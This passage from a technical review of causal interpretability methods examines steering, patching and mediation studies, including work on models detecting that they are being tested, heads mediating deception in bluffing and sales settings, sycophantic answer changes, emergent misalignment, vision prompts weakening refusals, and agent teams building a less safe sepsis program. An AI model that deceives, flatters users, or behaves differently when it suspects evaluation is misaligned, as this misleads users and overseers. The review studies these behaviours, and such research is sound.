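where $m$ is the average length of the activations at that layer and $\alpha$ is the strength. With $\alpha$ at 1 or −1, the added vector is as long as a typical activation. The experiment asks whether a push in this direction changes what the model writes.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". A researcher saves the activation at "Italy" in one layer, then runs the France prompt and overwrites the activation at "France" with it. If the model now answers "Rome", that activation carried the information about the country. If it still answers "Paris", the model may already have passed the information on to later words. Patching uses values that the model produces on an actual prompt, whereas steering can create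 activations that no prompt would produce.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if supplying it produces the behaviour. Ablation tests necessity and steering tests sufficiency. Patching can test either, depending on which run the researcher copies from.

A component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it. If a model has two parallel routes to the same answer, removing either one changes nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes cases of this "hydra effect", in which researchers ablated components they had identified as important and the behaviour survived. An ablation without effect is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part. Steering has the opposite weakness, because it can produce a behaviour by a route the model doesn't normally use, just as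 pressing on a closed eye makes people see flashes of light even though pressure plays no part in ordinary vision.

Wang and colleagues tested sufficiency as well, by deleting everything in the activation except the shared features. They measured how much of the answer's probability survived:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{p_{\text{shared only}} - p_{\text{nothing}}}{p_{\text{intact}} - p_{\text{nothing}}}$$

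Recovery averaged 1.05, so the shared features alone supported the answer slightly better than the full activation did. Random sets of the same size recovered 0.45 on average, but about 0.1 in Qwen3-8B and more than 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B. About 70% of Llama's active features were shared, so a random set of the same size also consisted mostly of shared features and was almost certain to score high.

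### The controls a study needs

Any large enough disturbance can change a model's answer, so researchers need to compare their intervention with a random one of equal size. For steering, this means adding a random vector of the same length. For ablation, it means removing the same number of other features, or enough of them to change the activation by the same amount. Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of comparison. When Qwen3-8B answered ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability by 0.94 on average, while removing random other active features lowered it by 0.18. The comparison is fair because the model had about as many other active features (49) as shared ones (51).

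The same control is much less reassuring for Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the shared features lowered the probability by 0.36, and removing other features lowered it by 0.20. Llama had only about five other active features on these questions, compared with 13 or 14 shared ones, so the others mattered at least as much per feature. Wang and colleagues describe the effects of their random controls as close to zero, which doesn't fit the results for this model.

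Researchers should also try several steering strengths. If a direction influences a behaviour, stronger steering should usually have a larger effect, up to the point where the model breaks down. Qwen3-32B, one of the models that Heidari and colleagues steered, returned empty responses at some combinations of layer and strength, and they left these out of their averages. A study of unsafe answers that included empty responses might count them as safe.

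Researchers should test a direction on different prompts from the ones used to compute it, because the direction may capture quirks of the original prompts. They should also choose the layer and steering strength without using the test prompts, because the best result from 30 layers may look strong by chance.

Finally, the model has to remain useful. A model that refuses everything has an unsafe rate of zero, so researchers need to check its performance on ordinary tasks and on harmless requests that sound harmful, such as asking how to kill a computer process.

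### Shifting image prompts towards text

An intervention on the modality gap produced one of the largest reported effects on safety. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, shifted the activations of three vision-language models towards the pattern produced by text alone. They ran each request in three forms: with its image, with a meaningless image, and with no image. If $h_o$, $h_c$ and $h_t$ are the activations in these three runs, the shifted activation is

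$$h^* = h_o + \alpha(h_t - h_c)$$

The difference $h_t - h_c$ estimates how the mere presence of an image changes the activation, and adding it is meant to undo that change. The shift was applied to the last token at every layer. One version computed a separate shift for each request, while the other used a single shift extracted from a set of example prompts.

The main test used VLSafe, a collection of 1,110 malicious requests paired with harmless pictures. The table gives the unsafe rates.

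| Model | With image | Text only | With image, shared shift | With image, separate shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 61.53% | 1.91% | 5.41% | 3.15% |
| LLaVA-13B | 31.80% | 0.68% | 4.95% | 0.79% |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.09% | 4.13% | 1.91% | 1.46% |

The shifts mostly preserved general ability. LLaVA-7B's score for open-ended questions about pictures went from 79.2 to 78.7 with the shared shift and 77.3 with separate ones, and its accuracy on science questions fell by about two points. A shift computed only from VLSafe also reduced LLaVA-7B's unsafe rate on a different set of jailbreak prompts, from 21.5% to 6.1%. Liu and colleagues varied the shift's strength between 0.7 and 1.2 and found that unsafe answers generally became rarer as it approached 1. The models became less informative at higher strengths.

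The text-only column adds to the evidence that forgetting during fine-tuning can't fully explain these failures. Even after fine-tuning, LLaVA-7B gave unsafe answers to only 1.91% of the requests when they came without images, so images must have interfered with its refusals.

Whether images interfere with safety because of the modality gap is a separate question. Liu and colleagues' result is some evidence for the gap, because they built their shift by comparing prompts with and without an image, rather than refusals with harmful answers, and adding it still restored refusals. But most of those prompts were harmful requests, which LLaVA-7B usually refused as text and often answered when an image came with them. The shift therefore includes the difference between being about to refuse and being about to comply, so adding it could restore refusals directly, whatever the reason the image weakened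 safety.

Choosing the last token makes this more likely. A model computes the first word of its answer from the last token's final activation. When the request comes with a blank image and the same blank image is used as the meaningless one, $h_o$ equals $h_c$, so with $\alpha = 1$ the formula replaces the activation with the text-only one. This is activation patching at a point where the computation that determines the start of the answer is nearly complete. It would tend to restore the text-only response under almost any theory of why images weaken refusals.

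The intervention also leaves the image tokens unchanged. The Modality Integration Rate that Yang and colleagues measured compares image tokens with text tokens, so changing one text token at the end of the prompt would barely alter it. Liu and colleagues therefore changed something that may be downstream of the gap, and the unsafe rate fell while the gap stayed nearly the same size.

ShareGPT4V's results suggest that the shift also pushes the model towards refusal. If it only cancelled the effect of the image, the unsafe rate should have returned to the text-only level of 4.13%, but it fell to 1.91%. The difference is small, and the judge adds some uncertainty, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified the answers using instructions that treated a safe response as equivalent to a refusal.

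The results also don't settle why some vision-language models are less safe than others. With images, LLaVA-7B's unsafe rate was 30 points higher than LLaVA-13B's, and the shared shift reduced the difference to half a point. This could be because the models' different responses to images caused the original difference, but any strong push towards refusal would also bring both rates close to zero.

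Two changes to the experiment would help separate these explanations. Researchers could compute the shift from harmless requests alone, which the model answers with or without an image, so that the difference between refusing and complying doesn't affect it. They could also compare its effect with that of random shifts of the same length. The study mainly compared the shifted model with models that had received extra safety training, which tests how useful the shift is but not why it works.

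### Steering evaluation awareness

Heidari and colleagues studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Their direction distinguished honesty-benchmark prompts from real user conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. They then had GPT-5.4 score the models' text for signs that a model thought it was being tested, from 0 (no sign) to 3 (changing its answer because of the test). At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0.

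They steered four of the six models. Steering towards the "test" side raised the average score in three of them, by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Results for Qwen3-32B were irregular. Steering towards the "real use" side did not consistently lower the score, but the unsteered averages were already below 0.1, so there was almost nothing to reduce. The experiment shows that the direction can produce talk of being tested, but not whether the direction is necessary when such talk occurs naturally.

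The vector came from prompts that mention evaluators, so it may also just make words about evaluation more likely, without making a model believe that it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues used random directions as a control for their classification and correlation results, but not for steering. The scores also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. A second version of the judge, with a scale from 0 to 100 and looser instructions, gave positive scores to more than half of the unsteered responses from the fully trained Olmo models, compared with 3% to 6% for the original judge. The second judge never scored the steered responses.

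Heidari and colleagues took their test prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, but scored only the models' talk about testing and not the honesty of their answers. This is the most important omission for safety, because the results don't show whether detecting a test makes a model behave more safely.

### When correlational and causal measures disagree

The same study compared its direction's scores with what the models wrote, prompt by prompt. The strongest Spearman correlation at any layer of any model was below 0.19, and in four of the six models random directions correlated at least as strongly. Yet steering along the direction changed what models wrote. The prompts in this comparison all came from the same benchmark and nearly all the responses scored 0, so there was little variation to correlate. Steering added vectors up to the length of a typical activation, which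 may be far outside the normal range, and such a large artificial change can have an effect even if natural differences between prompts have none.

In a more systematic comparison, Wang and colleagues calculated for each question how similar the model's active features were when it answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. They used three measures of similarity, including CC-SAE, the cosine of the angle between the two sets of feature activations. They then compared each measure with $\Delta p$, the drop in the answer's probability after ablating the shared features. Across five models and four sets of questions, the average Spearman correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.22. A question with above-median similarity had a 54% chance of an above-median causal effect, when 50% would mean no relationship.

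The correlations were weak partly because of a ceiling effect. For Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, the median drop was 1.00, the largest possible, so at least half of the questions had nearly the same drop. But correlations were also weak where the drops could vary more, as with Gemma-2-2B on the logic questions in LogiQA.

Comparing the five models with each other gives yet another result. The table shows the medians for LogiQA and the average correlation across questions within each model.

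| Model | Median similarity (CC-SAE) | Median causal effect ($\Delta p$) | Correlation within the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.14 |

Within every model, similarity and causal effect have a slightly positive correlation. Across the five models, the Pearson correlation between the two columns of medians is −0.69. It is also negative for the other three sets of questions, from −0.17 to −0.84. None of these is significant with five models, and differences between the autoencoders probably contribute, since Llama's has fewer than 20 active features at a time and Qwen's has exactly 100. A researcher with only the medians could still conclude that greater similarity makes the shared features matter less, which the results within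 the models contradict.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), from a project at Anthropic, tested whether tools that read activations help to predict the effects of an intervention. It introduced CHIVE, an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and investigates its causes by editing the prompt. In one case, a model made a coding error, apparently because the names of a function's parameters misled it. CHIVE could test this by renaming the parameters, collecting 30 new responses and measuring how often the error still occurred.

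Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript from a target model, a behaviour and one proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials it could also make five calls to a tool that read the target model's activations. The three tools tested were a sparse autoencoder, a tool that translated activations into ordinary language, and an "activation oracle", a model that answers questions about activations. No tool improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. This held for two target models and for predictors from three model families.

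The tools supplied some relevant information. In the coding case, one tool's output indicated that the model was probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which helped the predictor. But the tools usually described the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, both already visible in the transcript, without indicating that one caused the other. Other outputs were irrelevant or misleading and cancelled out the gains.

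Karvonen and colleagues point out that their test covers mostly simple behaviours, and that developers often use these tools to learn what a model believed, where there is no known answer to check against. They still recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive. The test used edits to prompts, so it doesn't show whether the tools could predict the effects of ablation or steering.

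### Critiques of causal claims and some replies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the scientists deliberately did not correct for the thousands of comparisons involved. The paper reports a similar result for an untrained BERT with random weights. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive, and a probe classified the reviews better than chance.

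Interventions avoid part of this problem. Researchers control the whole network, so they can determine exactly what happens when they overwrite an activation. The paper accepts that this effect has a unique value, but objects to the further claim that the mechanism is located in the altered component. If routes A and B can each produce a behaviour, a study that keeps only A and a study that keeps only B can both report a complete explanation. The paper proposes repeating each analysis on the same architecture with randomised weights and discarding findings that are no stronger in the trained network, though it calls this a very low bar.

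Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, object that researchers leave their identification assumptions unstated. These are the conditions under which an experiment's result supports a particular causal conclusion. For activation patching, they list three: the chosen components include all the causal routes, patching doesn't activate routes that are normally dormant, and the measured behaviour reflects the property of interest.

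In one experiment, researchers patched activations along a direction that seemed to represent a known feature, and the model's behaviour changed as expected. Patching along a different direction, at right angles to the first, produced the same change. The first result therefore hadn't shown that the behaviour depended on that feature.

Lin and Liu audited 30 papers on the internal workings of models and found none with a dedicated section on identification assumptions. However, the two people who coded the papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have seen such a section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. A smaller audit covered the main texts of ten papers. It also found no dedicated section, but six of the papers discussed their assumptions in part. Lin and Liu chose these ten papers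 deliberately, and only one person coded them, so the results don't show how common such discussion is across the field.

Lin and Liu's practical recommendation still holds despite these problems. They ask researchers to state whether a claim is causal, name the assumptions behind it, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions were wrong. For example, Liu and colleagues could have stated their assumption that their shift contained nothing specific to refusal, and then tested it with harmless prompts.

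One response to such criticism is "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers judge methods by their performance on measurable tasks and give less weight to finding a model's true mechanism. By that standard, the shift is valuable if it reliably makes LLaVA safer, even if nobody knows why. Joshi and colleagues reply that a developer can't tell from success on one task when the method will stop working, and that causal assumptions are useful because they indicate where a result should carry over.

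Another response accepts that some choices can't be objective. The essay *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* argues that researchers must decide what counts as a variable before they can apply any causal method. For example, a direction becomes "evaluation awareness" only because somebody gives it that name. The essay doesn't treat this as a reason to abandon the field, as long as researchers share both their code and how they chose and labelled their variables.

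### Whether mechanisms carry over between models

Testing an intervention on thousands of prompts in one model still gives a sample of one model. The test can establish that the intervention affects that model's answers, but not that another model works the same way.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify extending a finding from one model to another. He distinguishes five ways mechanisms in two models might correspond: they might do the same job, appear at the same point in training, occupy similar positions in the network, interact in similar ways with other components, or correspond to similar structures in the weights. Mechanisms that correspond in one of these ways may not correspond in the others.

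He tested this on attention heads that focus on the previous token, using Pythia models of four sizes, each trained several times from different random starting weights. These heads developed along similar paths across runs, and they developed earlier in the larger models. Their positions were less consistent. A researcher could therefore expect to find such heads in a new Pythia model, but ablating a particular head in a particular layer might not transfer even to a model that differed only in its starting weights.

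The steering results also vary between closely related models. In Olmo3-7B, the effect of the evaluation direction grew over successive stages of training, but in Olmo3-32B it was strongest in the base model, before the later training stages. Heidari and colleagues write in their abstract that steering effects grow at every stage, which is true only of the smaller model.

Repeating an intervention in several models helps most if the models differ in ways that might affect the result. Liu and colleagues found a large effect in all three of their models, but each combines a CLIP vision encoder with a version of the language model Vicuna. Even so, when they applied the shift only to layers 5 to 24, the unsafe rate was 3.49% for ShareGPT4V and 16.94% for LLaVA-7B. Results from three such similar models provide little evidence about a vision-language model with a different encoder, a different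 language model or safety training that included images.

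## Causal mediation analysis: how much of an effect passes through a given quantity

Suppose a developer changes how it trains a vision-language model, and both the modality gap and the unsafe rate fall. The smaller gap may have made the model safer, or the new training may have strengthened refusals in some other way and shrunk the gap as a side effect. Both could also be partly true. Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through a chosen quantity, called the mediator, and the part that doesn't.

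### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let $T$ be the training method, with 0 for the old one and 1 for the new one. $M(t)$ is the value a representation metric would take under training $t$, and $Y(t,m)$ is the unsafe rate under training $t$ if the metric had the value $m$. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, because researchers observe only some of them. From a run with the new training, researchers can observe $Y(1,M(1))$ but not $Y(1,M(0))$, the unsafe rate under the new training if the metric had stayed where the old training leaves it.

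With $E$ for the average over training runs, the three effects are

$$\text{Total effect} = E[Y(1,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))]$$

$$\text{Natural direct effect} = E[Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(0))]$$

$$\text{Natural indirect effect} = E[Y(0,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))]$$

The direct effect is the effect of changing the training while holding the metric at its old value. The indirect effect is the effect of keeping the old training but giving the metric the value it would have under the new training. These effects are called "natural" because the metric takes a value it would have under one of the two training methods, rather than one that researchers pick.

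Here are invented unsafe rates for all four combinations:

| | Metric at 5 (its value under the old training) | Metric at 2 (its value under the new training) |
|---|---|---|
| Old training | 40% | 28% |
| New training | 30% | 18% |

The total effect is 18 − 40 = −22 percentage points. The indirect effect is 28 − 40 = −12 and the direct effect is 30 − 40 = −10. So 12 of the 22 points, or 55% of the fall, pass through the metric.

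The two parts add up to the total effect because lowering the metric cuts the unsafe rate by 12 points under either training. If the bottom-left figure were 20% instead of 30%, the total and indirect effects would stay the same, but the direct effect would become −20 and the parts would add up to −32. The training and the metric would then interact, because lowering the metric would remove 12 points under the old training but only 2 under the new one. This could happen if the new training already made the model refuse most of the same requests.

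*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) shows that the indirect and direct effects always add up to the total if researchers measure the indirect effect under one training and the direct effect with the metric at its value under the other. In the second version of the example, the total of −22 splits into either an indirect effect of −12 and a direct effect of −10, or an indirect effect of −2 and a direct effect of −20. The share that passes through the metric is therefore 55% or 9%, and both are correct. Some statisticians measure the indirect effect under the new treatment instead, as *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) does. A published share is hard to interpret unless the study states which convention it used.

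The mediated share can also exceed 100%. If a training change lowers the unsafe rate by 12 points through the metric and raises it by 4 points in other ways, it falls by 8 points overall and the mediated share is 150%.

### Setting the mediator inside a network

Inside a network, researchers can fill in all four cells because they can rerun the same prompt with a component patched to any value. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought this approach to language models in a study of gender bias in GPT-2.

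Given "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. When the researchers replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They expressed effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. They measured the indirect effect through a neuron by running the nurse sentence with that neuron set to its value from the man sentence. They measured the direct effect by running the man sentence with the neuron held at its value from the nurse sentence.

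They repeated this with 17 sentence templates and 169 occupations. The average total effect was 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training. Patching the 4% of neurons with the strongest effects changed the ratio as much as patching all of them.

A second test used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". The researchers changed the pronoun and patched attention heads. Patching ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all 144. Many of the other 134 also had an effect, but in the opposite direction.

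Interaction mattered far more for neurons than for heads. In the small GPT-2, the effects of the individual neurons added up to 4.0, while patching all the neurons together gave 112.3, so adding up the individual effects would miss nearly all of the joint effect. For heads, the sum was within about 11% of the joint effect in every version of GPT-2.

### Sycophancy, deception and harmful answers

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied why models change a correct answer to a wrong one that the user prefers. They gave three models multiple-choice questions, mostly on science and medicine, with and without a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They kept only the questions on which adding this sentence changed the model's answer from right to wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these were about a third of the questions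 it reliably answered correctly without the sentence.

They then patched activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and calculated

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is how strongly the model prefers its original answer to the user's. This is an indirect effect divided by the total effect. It is 0 if the patch restores nothing and 1 if it fully restores the original preference.

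A component could score highly just because it helps the model output any answer. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues also ran a control with no opinion in the prompt, in which they swapped the letters attached to two answers. This changes the correct letter but involves no sycophancy. In Llama, patching the last token began to matter at layer 17 in the control and at around layer 12 when the user stated an opinion. The opinion therefore reached the last token before the model had settled on an answer. Patching four early heads cut sycophancy on the selected questions from 100% to 13.5%. In the other two models, Mistral and Gemma, the effect was spread over more heads.

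Eight of the ten most important early heads in Llama stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer instead of giving its letter, but only four did when the user just asked "Are you sure?" So even within one model, which heads mediate sycophancy depends on how the user applies pressure.

*The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) looked for attention heads that mediate deception in four reasoning models, using simulated settings where lying is advantageous, such as a bluffing game and a used-car sale. The researchers cut off the model's reasoning at various sentences, sampled 50 continuations from each point, and identified sentences that raised the chance of deception by more than 30 percentage points. They then patched in activations from an honest continuation of the same text.

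The researchers used the bluffing game to choose the smallest set of heads that at least halved the probability of the deceptive sentence, so a large effect on further rounds of the same game is unsurprising. The four other settings were a better test. In those, intervening on the same heads, which made up 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's total, reduced the probability by 31% to 77%. Intervening on random heads usually reduced it by less than 15%.

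The outcome in that experiment was the probability of one particular sentence, but a model can deceive using different wording. When Merrill and Srivastava steered one model through the selected heads and let it write freely, its deception rate fell only from 63.0% to 51.9%. They steered only the first 50 tokens, so a longer intervention might have done more.

The choice of outcome causes a more serious problem in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (Ganguli and Moraffah, 2026). Ganguli and Moraffah tested six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, that differed by a few words. They patched components from the harmless run into the harmful run and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved towards the harmless run's. Late MLP blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately, had the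 largest effect, and they concluded that these blocks cause harmful answers.

But a safety-trained model often refuses the harmful prompt and answers the harmless one. Moving towards the harmless run then means becoming more willing to comply, so the same blocks could be producing refusals. Measuring an outcome that distinguishes refusal from compliance would settle this.

### Choosing the mediator

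Researchers also have to decide what to treat as the mediator. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) compares the main options.

| Mediator | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | There are few to test | It carries many kinds of information at once |
| Neuron | It is small, and researchers can test every one | It often responds to several unrelated things |
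| Attention head | There are far fewer heads than neurons, and heads move information between tokens | It usually has several roles |
| Direction or subspace | It can match a concept spread over many neurons | There are infinitely many, so researchers need an extra method to find one |

A subspace is a set of directions that researchers change together. Researchers can also use groups of neurons, but $n$ neurons form $2^n$ possible groups, too many to test. Some concepts may not fit any single direction. For example, researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle. Mueller and colleagues suggest starting with layers to find the relevant region and then moving to smaller units.

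The mediated share tends to grow with the size of the mediator. In the GPT-2 study, patching every neuron had to reproduce the total effect, because the model then behaved exactly as if the prompt had changed. A high share for a whole layer may mean only that most of the information passes through it.

Small mediators can mislead in the opposite way. Ganguli and Moraffah found clear effects for layers and MLP blocks but no significant peak for small groups of neurons. They interpret this as evidence that a sparse set of neurons controls harmful answers, but the results are at least as consistent with an effect spread over many neurons that each contribute a little.

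### Backup components and counterweights

The hydra effect, in which a behaviour survives an ablation, takes its name from *The Hydra Effect* (2023). In the language model Chinchilla 7B, knocking out one attention layer made another increase its effect to compensate. Earlier researchers had suspected that such backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla's developers had not used dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

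Suppose head A adds 10 points to a model's tendency to refuse, and head B adds 8 points only when A is missing. Ablating A then lowers the tendency by 2 points. That is the correct effect of removing A, but it greatly understates what A does in the intact model. Researchers can look for B by ablating A and then testing the other heads again.

The measured share also depends on which prompt the patch starts from. For example, a change of prompt might affect two heads, either of which can pass on the full effect alone. If researchers start from the changed prompt and restore one head to its original value, the output stays the same because the other head still carries the effect, so the first head's mediated share is 0%. If they start from the original prompt and insert that head's changed value, they get the whole effect, and its share is 100%.

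*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) suggests that an apparent backup may instead be a component that was opposing the ablated one all along. If head C subtracts 8 points from the tendency to refuse whenever head A adds 10, ablating A also removes C's opposition, so the tendency again falls by only 2 points even though no component has taken over A's role. On one standard language task, all seven heads that fitted the study's account were opposing components of this kind.

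### Misleading subspaces

Patching a direction or subspace can produce an effect that the model's normal computation doesn't. Suppose two neurons have the values (0, 0) on a harmless prompt and (1, 0) on a harmful one. The first neuron responds to harm, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second affects refusal, but has the same value on both prompts. Copying both values from the harmful run into the harmless run changes nothing, so the neurons don't mediate refusal.

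If a researcher copies only the part of the activation along the direction that weights the two neurons equally, the values become (0.5, 0.5). This changes the second neuron, and the model becomes more likely to refuse. The researcher might conclude that this direction represents harm and controls refusal.

Patching a subspace can change a model's output by activating a dormant pathway. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion. The risk is greatest when researchers search for the subspace. Distributed alignment search, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), adjusts a subspace until patching it changes the output as the researchers' hypothesis predicts, and activating a dormant pathway can also produce that change.

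Wu, Geiger (who helped develop distributed alignment search) and colleagues dispute the criticism in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that researchers would want to accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

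Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace patching but discuss what further evidence it needs, so the disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. In the two-neuron example, a useful check is to patch both neurons completely and compare the effects. If patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole layer, the patch may have activated a dormant pathway. It could also have separated a real signal from another that normally cancels it, so a larger effect doesn't prove that the pathway was dormant.

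### When researchers can only observe the mediator

Across training runs, researchers usually can't set the mediator. They change the training, measure the metric and the unsafe rate in each finished model, and estimate the unseen combinations from the models they have. Imai and colleagues state two assumptions that make this possible:

$$\{Y(t',m),\,M(t)\} \perp T \mid X$$

$$Y(t',m) \perp M(t) \mid T=t,\,X$$

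The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", $t$ and $t'$ can each be the old or the new training, and $X$ stands for whatever the researchers measured before the training change. The first assumption is that no unmeasured confounder links the choice of training to the metric or the unsafe rate, which random assignment of the training ensures. The second is that no unmeasured confounder links the metric to the unsafe rate among models with the same training. Random assignment of the training doesn't ensure this, because it doesn't randomize the metric among those models.

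Another invented example shows how badly this can go wrong. Researchers assign the old or new training at random, but half of the starting models already refuse reliably and half don't, and nobody records which. The models that already refuse reliably have a lower metric and a lower unsafe rate, but the metric itself has no effect on safety.

| Training | Starting model | Metric | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
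| Old | Unreliable | 5 | 40% |
| Old | Reliable | 3 | 30% |
| New | Unreliable | 3 | 30% |
| New | Reliable | 1 | 20% |

The average unsafe rate falls from 35% to 25%, so the researchers correctly find a total effect of −10 points. The new training also lowers the average metric by 2. Within each training method, the unsafe rate is 5 points lower for each unit the metric is lower. Multiplying −2 by 5 gives an indirect effect of −10 points, so the researchers conclude that the whole improvement passes through the metric, when in fact none of it does.

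The same problem affects experiments on people. Imai and colleagues re-examine a study in which 136 students were randomly assigned to watch a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The original researchers thought the reports changed tolerance of the Klan by changing how much viewers cared about public order. But political ideology may affect both attitudes, and the experiment randomised only the reports. Even a randomised experiment can't test the second assumption directly, so Imai and colleagues recommend calculating how the estimate would change if there were an unmeasured confounder.

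*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used mediation analysis to study why teams of AI agents can behave less safely than one agent. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team of nine built it. The researchers attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves problems to the others. They measured this by having a language model read the transcripts and record, among other things, whether any agent had tested the finished program.

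The researchers chose whether a team or one agent did the work, but not whether anyone tested the program, so a manager agent that happened to divide the task well might have caused both more testing and a safer program. Their other experiments provide firmer evidence because they changed responsibility directly. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, and having the manager write a safety specification, brought teams' results back into the range of single agents' results.

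Measuring a confounder doesn't always solve the problem, because $X$ can include only variables from before the training change. If the new training improves a model's recognition of harmful requests, and that recognition affects both the metric and the unsafe rate, the two assumptions are no longer enough. *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis in cluster-randomized trials with post-treatment confounding* (2026) gives an example from patients with pain, in which adjusting for such a variable, their satisfaction with care after treatment had begun, left the estimated indirect effect about the same but changed the direct effect substantially.

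With released models, researchers don't assign the training either, so neither assumption is secure. Yang and colleagues controlled the training in their modality-gap experiment, but the second assumption could still be false there.

Researchers can sometimes avoid this by copying components between two models with the same architecture. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines models that misbehave widely after fine-tuning on harmful examples from a narrow area. The researchers inserted the outputs of fine-tuned attention heads into the original model and measured their contribution to a direction associated with misalignment. Three of the top five head positions were the same in every fine-tuned model. The experiment identifies heads that affect the direction, but it doesn't measure how much of the misbehaviour passes through them.

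Another option is to control the mediator during training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers ablated a direction linked to a misaligned persona throughout LoRA fine-tuning. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, but only to 4.4% when they ablated a random direction.

Mediation analysis also assumes that the outcome depends on the mediator's value, not on how that value was produced. Fine-tuning can violate this assumption. When researchers steered a model away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%, although ablating the direction under the same fine-tuning method lowered it. The weights probably adapted to counteract the steering, which left the model shifted towards the persona once the steering stopped.

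## Controlled training runs: changing the suspected cause and training again

In a controlled training run, researchers train two or more models identically except for one chosen difference, such as an extra term in the loss or a different set of training examples. This tests whether that difference causes the models to behave differently. The models share a developer, an architecture and a starting point, so none of these can explain a difference in behavior. Random choices in training could still explain it, as could side effects of the chosen change.

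### Lessons from research on generalization

Researchers have used this method on a very large scale to study generalization, how well a network does on data it did not see in training. Theorists had proposed dozens of measures that can be computed from a trained network and should be higher in networks that generalize worse. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested more than 40 of them on image classifiers in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019).

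"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" varied seven settings, including depth, learning rate and batch size, with three values each. Covering every combination took $3^7 = 2{,}187$ networks, and repeats and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000. Training stopped at about the same training loss for every network, because otherwise differences in loss alone would have predicted much of the outcome.

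A measure can correlate with generalization across all these networks just by tracking one influential setting. Jiang and colleagues imagine a measure that reflects a network's depth perfectly but is random among networks of equal depth. Its rank correlation with the generalization gap (how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data) would be 0.362. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over the seven settings. The imaginary measure scores only 0.11 on this test. Some real measures scored far lower. One, derived from a theoretical bound, should have risen as generalization got worse but tended to fall, whichever of the seven settings changed.

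Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object that averages hide failures. They trained pairs of networks that differed in one setting and checked whether a measure $C$ and the generalization gap $G$ changed in the same direction:

$$\text{Sign-error} = \frac{1}{2}\,E\left[1 - \text{sgn}(G'-G)\cdot\text{sgn}(C'-C)\right]$$

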